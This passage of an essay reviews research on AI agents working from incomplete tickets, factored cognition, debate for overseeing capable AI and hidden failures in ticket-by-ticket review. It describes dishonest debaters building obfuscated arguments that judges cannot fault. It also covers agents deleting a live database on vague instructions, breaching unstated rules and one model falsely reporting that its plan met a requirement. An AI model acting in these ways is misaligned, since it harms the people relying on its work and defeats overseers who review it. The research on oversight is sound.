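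The coverage figures may miss some correct outcomes because the judge looked for signs of each point in the record of the run. An agent that left comma-separated files alone because it never thought of touching them might get no credit, even though leaving them alone was right.

### What agents work out for themselves

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured inference more directly. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could complete, or at least make substantial progress on, and ran each degraded task several times. They called a gap outcome-critical if the agents never succeeded, and divergent if the agents succeeded in only some runs. If the agents succeeded every time, the researchers called the gap benign, since the agents had evidently supplied the missing information.

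The researchers made 233 degraded versions of 13 office tasks. Of these, 146 had outcome-critical gaps, 54 had divergent gaps and 15 had benign ones. In the other 18, the deletion produced a different task that made sense on its own. These proportions don't describe ordinary tickets, though, because the software prioritized deleting details that looked both vital and hard to guess.

Agents did much better when they had code to read. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems in large codebases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the degraded tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 96% of the originals. Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Sonnet 4.5 used it in 11% of runs and its score did not improve, while GPT-5.2 used it in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%.

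The Sonnet result supports the view that little is lost, since an agent with access to a repository filled most of the gaps without asking anyone. But the researchers selected the gaps so that a third were benign, and one success in three attempts is a lenient standard when an organization doesn't know which attempt to keep. GPT-5.2's result suggests that some of the missing information wasn't in any code. The study covered five models from late 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since replaced theirs.

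### When agents ask

How often an agent asks depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of programming runs, but in 79% of runs on the office tasks and 73% on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that use many different online tools. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of the MCP-Atlas runs and never in the programming runs. Agents may ask less about code because a large codebase looks as though it contains the answer.

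A sentence in the prompt also changes how often an agent asks questions. Over 300 MCP-Atlas runs, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, and it asked 266 questions. When they told it that the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. The user's help increased progress by 25.6 percentage points with the patient user and 16.7 with the busy one. An organization that instructs its agents not to bother people is accepting less progress in exchange for fewer interruptions, possibly without knowing how much progress it loses.

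How often agents ask also depends on the harness. Huang and colleagues found that agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the degraded runs in AM-Bench, while the average for each of the other three harnesses was between 8.5% and 10.7%. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, saw the same effect with a single model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. They suspect that Codex makes asking an explicit option and OpenCode doesn't. Symphony is among the harnesses that discourage asking more, because it can treat a request for human input as a failure.

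Agents ask most readily when they can see what is missing. Ji and colleagues tested this by varying separate parts of an instruction. Agents asked steadily more often as the object of the instruction became less clear, but the increase was uneven as the intended action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30% of runs with the clearest wording, 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness, and 50% at the vaguest. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that can see four branches of code can ask which one to delete, but has nothing definite to ask about when the purpose is unclear. If they are right, agents will tend to ask about objects and files, and seldom about why anybody wants the work.

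### Guessing at the target

The same study uses a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to test what happens when agents go ahead. It covers 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran commands without human approval. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4. The first two are small models, well behind the best now on sale.

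Depending on the pairing, agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this range as a share of all runs. The correct figure for all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often didn't act.

Unclear targets caused most of the damage. When the instruction identified its object uniquely, agents that acted did exactly the right thing 67.9% of the time. At the vaguest level, where a phrase like "the old one" fits several objects, they did so 8.6% of the time and changed a wrong object in 75.1% of runs. Vagueness about the action did less harm, since agents that knew which branch to change could often work out what to do to it. Correct results fell from 50.9% to 29.4% in that case.

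Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake could do more damage. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or live ones. A cautious employee who wasn't sure which database to clear would think harder if customers were using one of them.

Ji and colleagues link these results to accidents such as one at PocketOS in 2026. An agent there was reportedly working on a task for the company's test system, but its instructions did not confine it to that system. It deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car rental firms that depended on them. The researchers acknowledge that a real workplace offers context and human checks that their containers lack. A colleague might know, for example, that "the old one" means the branch everybody complained about last week. An agent given the vaguest instructions had no such history to consult, so it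 could reliably identify the right target only by stopping to ask.

### What an answer is worth

Asking questions helps only if the agent asks about the right things and uses the answers. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both steps in *ICAE-Bench*. They gave agents short, vague requests for 480 complete programs and let them ask a simulated product manager up to 16 questions to uncover hidden requirements. The agents recovered between 44.3% and 73.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8's programs passed the most tests, at 38.2%. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude but passed slightly fewer tests. All six models tested now have newer versions.

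On a smaller set of 50 programs, the researchers attached every available answer to the vague request, so the models did not need to ask. Four of the six still did worse than they did with a single complete specification. They had the missing information in pieces but did not use all of it. This casts doubt on the assumption behind AM-Bench's estimate, that an agent whose question is answered performs like one given the full request from the start. It also suggests that adding many clarifying comments to a ticket is a poor substitute for rewriting it.

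People who have to answer would rather get a few useful questions than many idle ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to tell the difference. Their example is a travel assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. If it asks which airline the traveler prefers, it learns something about the traveler and is no closer to a choice. If it asks when they have to arrive, it can pick the flight. They define the value of a question as

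g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where h is the conversation so far and z is the thing to ask about. Q is the result the agent can expect if it asks about z, and V is the result it can expect if it carries on as it normally would. It is the trade-off that faces a planner deciding whether to add a line to a ticket, moved to the moment when the agent has the ticket in hand.

To estimate g, the researchers restart the same conversation several times with the same hidden goal. They make the agent ask a question in some restarts and let it carry on in others, then compare the average results. They use these comparisons to train a separate controller to predict which questions are worth asking, and to train the agent to act on the answers. They repeat the process throughout training because, as the agent improves, it may no longer need a question that used to help. After training, the controller asks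 only when it predicts a positive value, although the agent may still ask questions of its own.

In all ten settings, the trained model scored higher than every other method tested. Its score on a travel-planning test rose from 26.7% to 63.7%, while the next best method reached 50.5%. Its accuracy at telling incomplete requests from complete ones rose from 65.7% to 84.0%. But on a test of requests with several pieces missing, it cleared up all of them in only 34.9% of tasks.

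All the users were simulated, and the method needs to replay one conversation many times, which real users would not tolerate. The training also rewards a question when the answer improves the agent's score. If the score doesn't count a broken privacy rule, asking about privacy earns no reward and the agent learns not to ask. Somebody has to know about an unstated rule and build it into the scoring before training can teach an agent to check for it.

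### Training a model to look for the purpose

Developers also try to improve the inferences agents make when they don't ask for clarification. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document that describes how the company wants them to behave. Its guidance is that Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should consider the deeper goal behind them.

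At the shop, an agent that displayed "EXC-04" to customers would be reading its ticket too literally. An agent that found the epic, saw that the managers wanted fewer phone calls, and removed the phone number from the website would be reading the ticket far too liberally, even though it would meet the target. An agent between these extremes would translate the code into words and perhaps suggest adding a new delivery date. No rule identifies that middle reading for every ticket, which may be why the constitution relies more on explaining Anthropic's reasons than on listing instructions. Ryle would have expected this, since someone still has to judge how a rule applies.

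The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Measuring that effect would require giving the same incomplete tickets to a model trained on the constitution and to an otherwise identical model trained without it.

An agent can also learn what people want from the things it isn't allowed to do. A restriction is sometimes the only trace of a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose an agent building the shop's tracking link for neighbors finds that it has no permission to read the address field. It could stop and ask why. If it instead takes the address from an old export file, the link will work, but the person who approves it may not know that the field was restricted.

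## Whether workers who see only a fragment can do the whole

An agent with an incomplete ticket can search, ask or guess. But even if every agent handles its ticket well, perhaps none of them can see how the pieces should fit together. In 2018 AI safety researchers began testing an extreme version of this arrangement, which they called factored cognition. It means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole.

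### Why researchers wanted workers with little context

The main proponents were the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Ought, a nonprofit research lab. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of, and you will probably fail. You could do much more if you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers at once. If each copy could delegate in the same way, there would be 10,000 workers on the second level and a million on the third, and none of them would spend more than 15 minutes on the problem.

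Nobody could employ a million assistants for every question, so Christiano's plan alternates two steps. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several AI assistants. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the answers the whole team would have given, but faster. That model then serves as the assistant in the next round.

The approach was meant to help people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers usually train a model by rewarding good results, which works only while somebody can tell good results from bad ones. If a model produces a plan too complicated for its overseers to judge, they may reward the model because the plan looks good. If the work were split into small steps, a person could check each one, and a bad plan would get through only if many people each approved a piece of it. Ought's researchers called this a much better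 starting point, though far from a guarantee.

The hope rests on four premises:

1. People can split a hard task into self-contained subtasks.
2. A worker who knows little beyond one subtask can do it well.
3. The answers combine into an answer to the original task without anyone grasping the whole.
4. Checking the steps is enough to check the result.

Workers who each see only a fragment can multiply two numbers. To multiply 37 by 46, one worker can calculate 37 × 40, another 37 × 6, and a third can add 1,480 and 222. None of them needs to know what the result is for, and if each step is right, the answer of 1,702 is right. Ought's researchers expected far more trouble with an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student reaches that exercise after weeks of building up concepts, but a worker has only 15 minutes.

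An organization that gives tickets to separate agents and approves the results one at a time relies on weaker versions of the same premises. The refinement conditions define when a set of subgoals guarantees a goal, but they don't ensure that anyone can find such a set, least of all workers who can't see the goal.

### The programming relay

Ought tried an early version with programmers from September to November 2018. They worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematics and working code. The first player read the puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player, who had seen none of this, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone produced the right answer, which the website could confirm.

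The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some of the others may have gone unsolved only because players stopped picking them up. The organizers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. Spread evenly, 48 hours comes to 72 minutes per puzzle, or about seven turns, but only 25 of the 40 puzzles had more than five players. The organizers ran no controlled comparison with people working alone, so in their 2020 account they concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay.

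The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on one puzzle and did not solve it. Their program kept a record of the digits in a number, and one line wrongly entered the first digit as "False". The line was still there when the last player finished. A player would have had to understand both the puzzle and the code to find it, and the organizers thought the ten minutes each player had was too short for that.

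One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read it. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that test in ten minutes without understanding the larger problem. But somebody first had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the test, and nobody in the relay had much time for that. Several players used their turns to tidy the notes for later players.

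These results apply only partly to AI agents, because an agent reads ten pages in seconds and may have hours to work on a ticket. Relay players could also read the entire puzzle, so the experiment tested the effect of short working time more than the effect of seeing only a fragment.

### Judging one step of an argument

Ought limited what workers could see in a study published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a complete movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false, and then argued for it either way. A second expert picked quotes from the review that undermined the argument.

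The judges never saw the review. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the claim and quotes supported each subclaim, but each judge saw only one step. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim, while others assumed the subclaims were true and judged whether the claim followed from them.

At least four judges estimated how likely each step was to be valid. The researchers took a chosen percentile of the estimates and compared it with a threshold. If four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail at any higher threshold. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its case passed.

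| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a two-layer case (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who rejected every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the judges with fragments did learn something about a text they had never seen. At depth 2, however, they rejected more than half of the true claims.

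Even this modest result is overly favorable, because the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. They did so separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones rare. Other settings gave 59% or 55% at depth 2. They also found no clear difference between depths 1 and 2, although factored cognition depends on extra layers helping. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, knowing the experiment's purpose.

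The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also leaned toward approval, with an average estimate above 50% for most steps, even where the expert had written the claim to be false.

The researchers examined why nine false claims had passed under one of the settings. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim showed that the excitement was about its politics.

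Other mistakes happened because the necessary context wouldn't fit in a quote. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by a quote calling them "rich kids angry at their parents." The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. The researchers describe such claims as more than 60% likely given the quote and less than 10% likely given the whole review. Rebuttals were limited to 200 characters, but the clues needed to correct the misreading were scattered over a text of about 5,000 characters. A ticket's purpose can be just as scattered, across a tracker, old messages and people's memories.

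### Wentworth's objection and the replies

In 2022 another AI safety researcher, John Wentworth, argued that experience at work should already have settled the question, though he presented his argument as deliberately one-sided. A tree of workers who each answer a small question for the worker above is a bureaucracy, and he observed that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help. In his view, they still do badly because coordination and clear boundaries between jobs are scarce.

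Wentworth's main example was a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but little about law, while the lawyer knows the law but little about the business. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to learn how to combine such knowledge, but Wentworth still expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to get a much better one. He said he had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could write code did far better than a designer and an engineer working together. This is one person's experience, but it is close to the situation of a product manager who writes tickets.

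Other researchers replied that AI workers would not form an ordinary bureaucracy, because copies of one model need not compete for credit or promotion. Economists trace much of the inefficiency of large organizations to such conflicts of interest. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another contributor gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, but they had trouble finding out how much each activity was worth to the others. They saved hours of negotiation every week by charging each person for the infection risk they brought home.

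A second reply did partly persuade Wentworth. If all the workers are copies of one model, developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy will follow it, while a company has to train each employee. He accepted this point and said people should test it, but he did not accept that trees far larger than any human organization might do better, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

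Teams that use tickets already benefit from copying, since Symphony gives every agent the same workflow file and nobody has to teach the procedure twice. But workers can share a procedure without knowing what the owner wants. A supporter of Wentworth's view described engineering teams of ten whose members had to keep explaining things to one another until their understanding overlapped heavily. Sometimes the best answer to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, or finding out that the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's needs. This is close to Naur's account of a program's theory, and it implies that workers need this overlap to notice when work has been split badly, even though it looks wasteful on a chart of tasks.

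### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even if the splitting works and every piece gets done, it may be impossible to check the result by checking the pieces. Researchers met this problem while testing debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement until a human judge can settle one small point. The narrowing is necessary because the number of pieces multiplies with each level of splitting. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that a problem that splits into q parts at each of d levels has qᵈ pieces at the bottom, which is 15,625 for five parts and six levels.

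*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people played all the roles. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which the paper calls the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could only say that any given step had a small chance of containing the error. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

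Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knew. A standard test proves that it isn't prime without revealing the factors. A dishonest debater who insists that it is prime can pick some number X and claim first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X, and second that it has none larger. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell could find the factors.

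Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. To construct one, the debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then asserts it and repeats the process. After enough rounds, a wrong answer rests on several false subclaims. The debater doesn't need to know which ones are false, so close questioning may not expose them.

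They concluded that the problem limits amplification as well as debate. People can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find even a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a judge who spot-checks it sees almost the same thing as in a flawed one.

A software team has an advantage over these judges because it can run the finished product. The shop can count its phone calls next December. A disappointing count would show that something was wrong, but not which of forty merged changes caused the problem, and the damage would already be done.

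### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, not find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the argument is obfuscated and neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can give the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover loses because it can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

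They apply this to a large pull request. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The prover has to supply enough evidence that the code probably works even if the reviewer doubts any single test, so a submission doesn't win just because it is too complicated to fault.

The method also rejects some true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest prover a win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. For example, suppose an argument needs 100 independent subclaims to be true. The conclusion is about 90% likely if each subclaim is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely if each is 99% likely. No human judge can reliably tell 99.9% from 99%, so the argument is unstable and the prover would have to find another one.

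Their second guarantee, which doesn't need stability, is that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. Both guarantees are theorems about idealized debaters. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main one. Three members of the group found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision includes the corrected definition. If the theorems carry over to real systems, checking steps can be enough after all, but only for work that somebody has split into a robust set of pieces.

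### A task that splits perfectly

The clearest success so far is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models make all of them without a mistake.

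Their system, MAKER, gives each agent a single move. The agent sees the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move with the position that results. Several agents answer the same question, and the system takes the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. It throws away answers that are too long or badly formatted, since these often come from a confused model. If each answer is right with probability p and there are s steps, the chance of finishing without an error is at least

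P = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

assuming that the agents' errors are independent. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a system without voting (k = 1) has practically no chance. A lead of two votes gives about 35%, and three votes, which MAKER used, gives 99.9%. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap one even then, so on this task narrow work and repeated checking made up for a lack of ability.

But Meyerson and colleagues deliberately gave the agents both the strategy and the division into steps, to test whether models can carry out instructions without also testing whether they can work out what to do. The puzzle also splits perfectly, because the position of the disks contains everything about the past that matters and a correct series of moves is guaranteed to solve it.

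Voting corrects only mistakes that the voters don't share. If five agents build the shop's order page without knowing about the address rule, all five may show the address, and the vote will be unanimous.

### When AI agents split the work themselves

Most tasks don't come already divided, so an AI planner has to find a way to split them. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain when splitting a task helps. They treat the record of a finished task as a graph, with an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if the later decision would have been noticeably worse without the earlier one. An arrow is a bridge if removing it cuts the graph in two. Because the bridge is the only link between the two parts, a second agent can take one part and needs to receive very little.

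Comparing three couriers' prices is easy to split among workers, because each one can report a few figures to whoever writes the comparison. Rewriting the order page is harder to split, because the layout depends on which statuses exist, the statuses depend on what the courier's system returns, and an unexpected finding about any of these can change the others.

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with four methods that split the work among up to four agents. Three were existing methods, and the fourth was their own, SAIGE, which starts another agent only where it predicts a bridge. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each out of 100:

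| Type of task | One agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Building a code repository from a specification | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were similar. Splitting helped most with research and everyday tasks, and the existing methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming. Yuan and colleagues later examined the records and found fewer bridges in the programming tasks. That fits their explanation, though programming also differs from research in other ways.

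SAIGE's score on everyday tasks fell when the work could be split further, from 71.8 with a limit of four agents to 64.0 with six, and to 63.2 when four agents could pass work down through three levels. Yuan and colleagues suspect that four agents was about right because these tasks averaged 2.8 bridges. Christiano's tree, by contrast, needs each further level to make the whole more capable.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that decide for themselves whether to split a task. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each ran on 354 programming tasks, once with permission to start other agents and once without. On SWE-bench Verified, where each task is one small fix, the permission cut Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, and made no difference to Codex's. On LoopsBench, whose tasks run to tens of thousands of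 lines of code, Claude Code rose from 7.1% to 21.4% and Codex from 21.4% to 25.0%, while Kimi Code stayed at 25.0%. The LoopsBench sample had only 28 tasks, so Claude Code's gain was four tasks. Overall, the agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens when they could split the work, and they usually took longer.

The two studies' results differ on building a repository from a specification. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, all three existing methods did worse than a single agent, but in Li and colleagues' tests, Codex and Claude Code both did better with help. Different models and methods may explain the difference. Codex, for example, does part of the work itself and starts few assistants, so one agent still sees the whole.

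### What gets lost between planner and worker

Li and colleagues also read the records of all 1,062 runs in which splitting was allowed and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them. Incomplete briefs account for only 23 of the failures, or 2.9%, which suggests that narrow instructions were not the main trouble. In another 16 cases, the planner left a necessary part of the work unassigned. Kimi Code once assigned five agents to a project's utilities, documentation, examples and other parts, and none to its core module.

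Far more often, agents overwrote one another's work or leaked files into a shared workspace, or planners ran out of time. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes it divided 22 of the program's commands among 20 agents, gave each agent clear instructions, and waited for all of them to finish because it assumed they had two hours. The deadline cut off 18 of the 20. The result passed 92 of 440 tests, and one command that had been assigned to a single agent was missing.

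This is good evidence that current AI planners can usually pass on what they know. It is weaker evidence about intent, because the official tests measured success and the planner normally started with a specification, documentation or a working program to copy. Earlier systems seem to have done worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews a 2025 analysis of seven multi-agent systems in which about 42% of failures came from specification and system design. That category is broad and includes vague roles and missing rules for when to stop.

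Agents that work side by side can also lose a shared plan in other ways. In the CooperBench tests, which *AECP* (2026) summarizes, some agents ignored changes that a partner had announced, and some failed to make promised changes that a partner was relying on. Others never exchanged the facts they needed to make a joint decision.

### How tickets differ from factored cognition

The strictest condition in Ought's experiments was that the judges could not open the movie review. An agent with a ticket is less restricted, since it can usually search the code and may be able to read the epic. Being able to look things up helps. When Yuan and colleagues stopped SAIGE's agents from fetching information from one another as needed, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.2.

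Designers of AI planners still disagree about how much a worker should see. In the workflow described in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), each new agent starts with only its own task, so that earlier mistakes and irrelevant details can't mislead it. *OneDayAgent* (2026) also splits a request into bounded subtasks, but its harness keeps the original request as the intent that every subtask must serve.

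Keeping the original request preserves the intent only if the request contains it. The requests in the factored cognition experiments did. The relay players had an exact question and a website that recognized the right answer, the judges had a definite claim about a review, and MAKER had a final position for the disks. Because these goals were complete from the start, the experiments could measure only what was lost when the work was divided.

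The shop's epic, by contrast, gives the target for phone calls but not the reason for it, which is to stop callers from canceling their orders. Even if every ticket repeated the epic word for word and every agent read it, an agent could still put a one-click cancel button beside each late parcel. Fewer customers would phone, but the shop would lose orders it was trying to keep.

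## Failures that ticket-by-ticket review does not show

The overseer who reviews that cancel button has the text of one ticket and one result (the changed lines, the test results and perhaps a video). They can judge whether the result meets the ticket, but they can't detect a failure if a project with nothing wrong could have produced the same ticket and result.

### Five kinds of hidden failure

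An overseer has no ticket to reject when nobody wrote one for a necessary part of the work. Suppose the shop builds its tracking page and no one thinks to add a link to the order confirmation email. Every ticket passes, but customers don't know the page exists and keep phoning. The planner could find the gap by comparing the list of tickets with the epic. Support staff could find it when callers say they didn't know they could look up a parcel.

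Two tickets can conflict even when each result is right on its own. The courier-status task requires the page to refresh every ten minutes. Suppose the courier charges for lookups, and another ticket limits the shop to one lookup per parcel per hour. Once both changes are live, the page refreshes every ten minutes, but the status it shows may be an hour old. Merge software warns about edits to the same lines, but these edits could be in different files. A developer who knew about both tickets could see the conflict.

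A composition failure can happen even when no ticket is missing and no tickets conflict. The card company, for example, emailed its warnings to mailboxes that nobody read. Reviewers could not have seen this in the pull requests, which would have looked the same if every customer had read their email, but an employee who took calls from locked-out customers could tell that something was wrong.

An agent can also breach a constraint that its ticket doesn't mention, for example by showing the delivery address on the tracking page shared with neighbors. An overseer who compares the page with the ticket will approve it. Finishing the task doesn't show that an agent followed the rules, since AM-Bench's agents finished about as often without the rules as with them. An employee who remembers the complaint that led to the address rule would object, and so might the customer whose address appeared.

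Finally, the goal may change after the planner has written the tickets. Suppose that in October the shop switches to a courier that texts customers a delivery time, and most of the remaining calls are about returns. Agents keep completing the tracking tickets correctly. The managers who chose the courier know this work matters less, but they may never open the ticket tracker. A ticket's description can also go out of date as people discuss the ticket. When OpenAI examined faulty benchmark tasks, it noted that people wrote open-source issues to collaborate, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the merged code and the tests don't always match.

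Somebody could have seen the failure in each of these cases, but usually not while approving a pull request. More generally, a worker who sees only a fragment of the work cannot judge or object to the purpose of the whole.

In practice, overseers often know more than what is in the ticket. A senior developer who reviews all of the shop's changes may remember the lookup limit when the refresh ticket arrives. But this protection depends on one person's memory, and it weakens as agents produce more changes or the team splits reviews among more people.

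### The arithmetic of twenty reviews

A set of n tickets contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 tickets have 190 pairs that could conflict. Reviewing each ticket separately does not check any of these pairs for conflicts. Going from 20 tickets to 40 doubles the number of reviews but raises the number of pairs to 780, about four times as many.

Most pairs are unrelated, but even rare conflicts add up. If each pair has a hypothetical 1 in 500 chance of conflicting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict among 190 pairs is 1 − 0.998¹⁹⁰, or about 32%.

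Good design reduces the number of pairs that matter. If a planner can arrange 20 tickets in four groups of five, so that only tickets in the same group affect one another, just 40 pairs remain. Parnas's information hiding aims at this kind of separation, but the planner has to get the groups right. The refresh task belongs to the order page and the lookup limit belongs to the courier connection, so a sensible planner might well have put them in different groups.

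A separate calculation covers tickets that depart from the purpose on their own. Suppose agents depart from it in one ticket in ten, and the overseer catches 70% of those departures and has them fixed. Each merged ticket then has a 97% chance of being free of a departure. If the chances are independent, the chance that all 20 are free is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

So an overseer who does well on single tickets would still let at least one departure from intent through in nearly half of 20-ticket projects. For a 95% chance that all 20 tickets are free of departures, each ticket would need about a 99.7% chance of being free of them.

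Errors in different tickets are not independent when they share a cause. Twenty agents may run on the same model with the same workflow file, and one planner who misunderstood the managers may have written all their tickets. If the only source of error is a single misunderstanding that has a 3% chance of occurring and spoils every ticket, all 20 tickets are free of departures from intent 97% of the time. If instead no two departures ever occur in the same project, the chance that all 20 are free of them is 1 − 20 × 0.03, or 40%. These are the two extremes, so when each ticket has a 97% chance of being free of departures, the chance that all 20 are must lie between 40% and 97%.

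When errors tend to be shared across tickets, a project is more likely to have none, but any errors are harder to notice because 20 results based on the same misunderstanding are consistent with one another. An overseer who does notice one can look for the rest, which also makes the tickets less independent.

### How errors pass between levels of a goal

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, describe what can go wrong between a goal and its subgoals. They work at Surge AI, a company that produces training data. Their example is a review of a firm's software subscriptions, which should end in a recommendation on which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. They split it into eight steps, including finding the renewal dates, pulling usage data and putting prices on a common basis, and most of the steps split further. They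 give four examples of breakdowns:

- **A sensible local goal is wrong for the whole.** Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes them easier to compare, but hides the fact that one annual contract renews automatically next week.
- **A fact gets lost between levels.** The agent notices that most of a tool's activity comes from service accounts, which belong to programs, but passes on only the human logins. A heavily used tool then looks idle.
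- **A subtask succeeds and damages the whole.** Canceling a cheap, little-used tool closes the budget gap but breaks an integration that another tool depends on.
- **A result is consistent but incomplete.** A spending list taken from the finance workbook contains no contradictions, but it omits subscriptions that employees charged to individual cards.

If each step were a ticket, an overseer could reasonably approve all four results. The monthly costs, for instance, are correct. The overseer would see the problem with them only by reading the cost table next to the renewal dates, which came from a different step.

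Ritchie and colleagues found similar breakdowns in the records of real runs. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, none of which involved programming, and its success rate on the programming problems in SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. To learn what had changed, they compared the model's failed attempts at 103 office and programming tasks before training with its successful attempts at the same tasks afterward.

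One task was to plan a student's courses, all of which had to be at second-year level. The untrained model noted this rule and correctly ruled out STAT1010. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it chose STAT1010 and reported that every course met the rule. In a library task, the untrained model read part of a spreadsheet and made a file of 44 history books. It checked the file but not whether it had read the entire catalog. The trained model compared two views of the spreadsheet and confirmed that both contained the same 347 history authors. An overseer who received only the 44-book file would have found it tidy and consistent.

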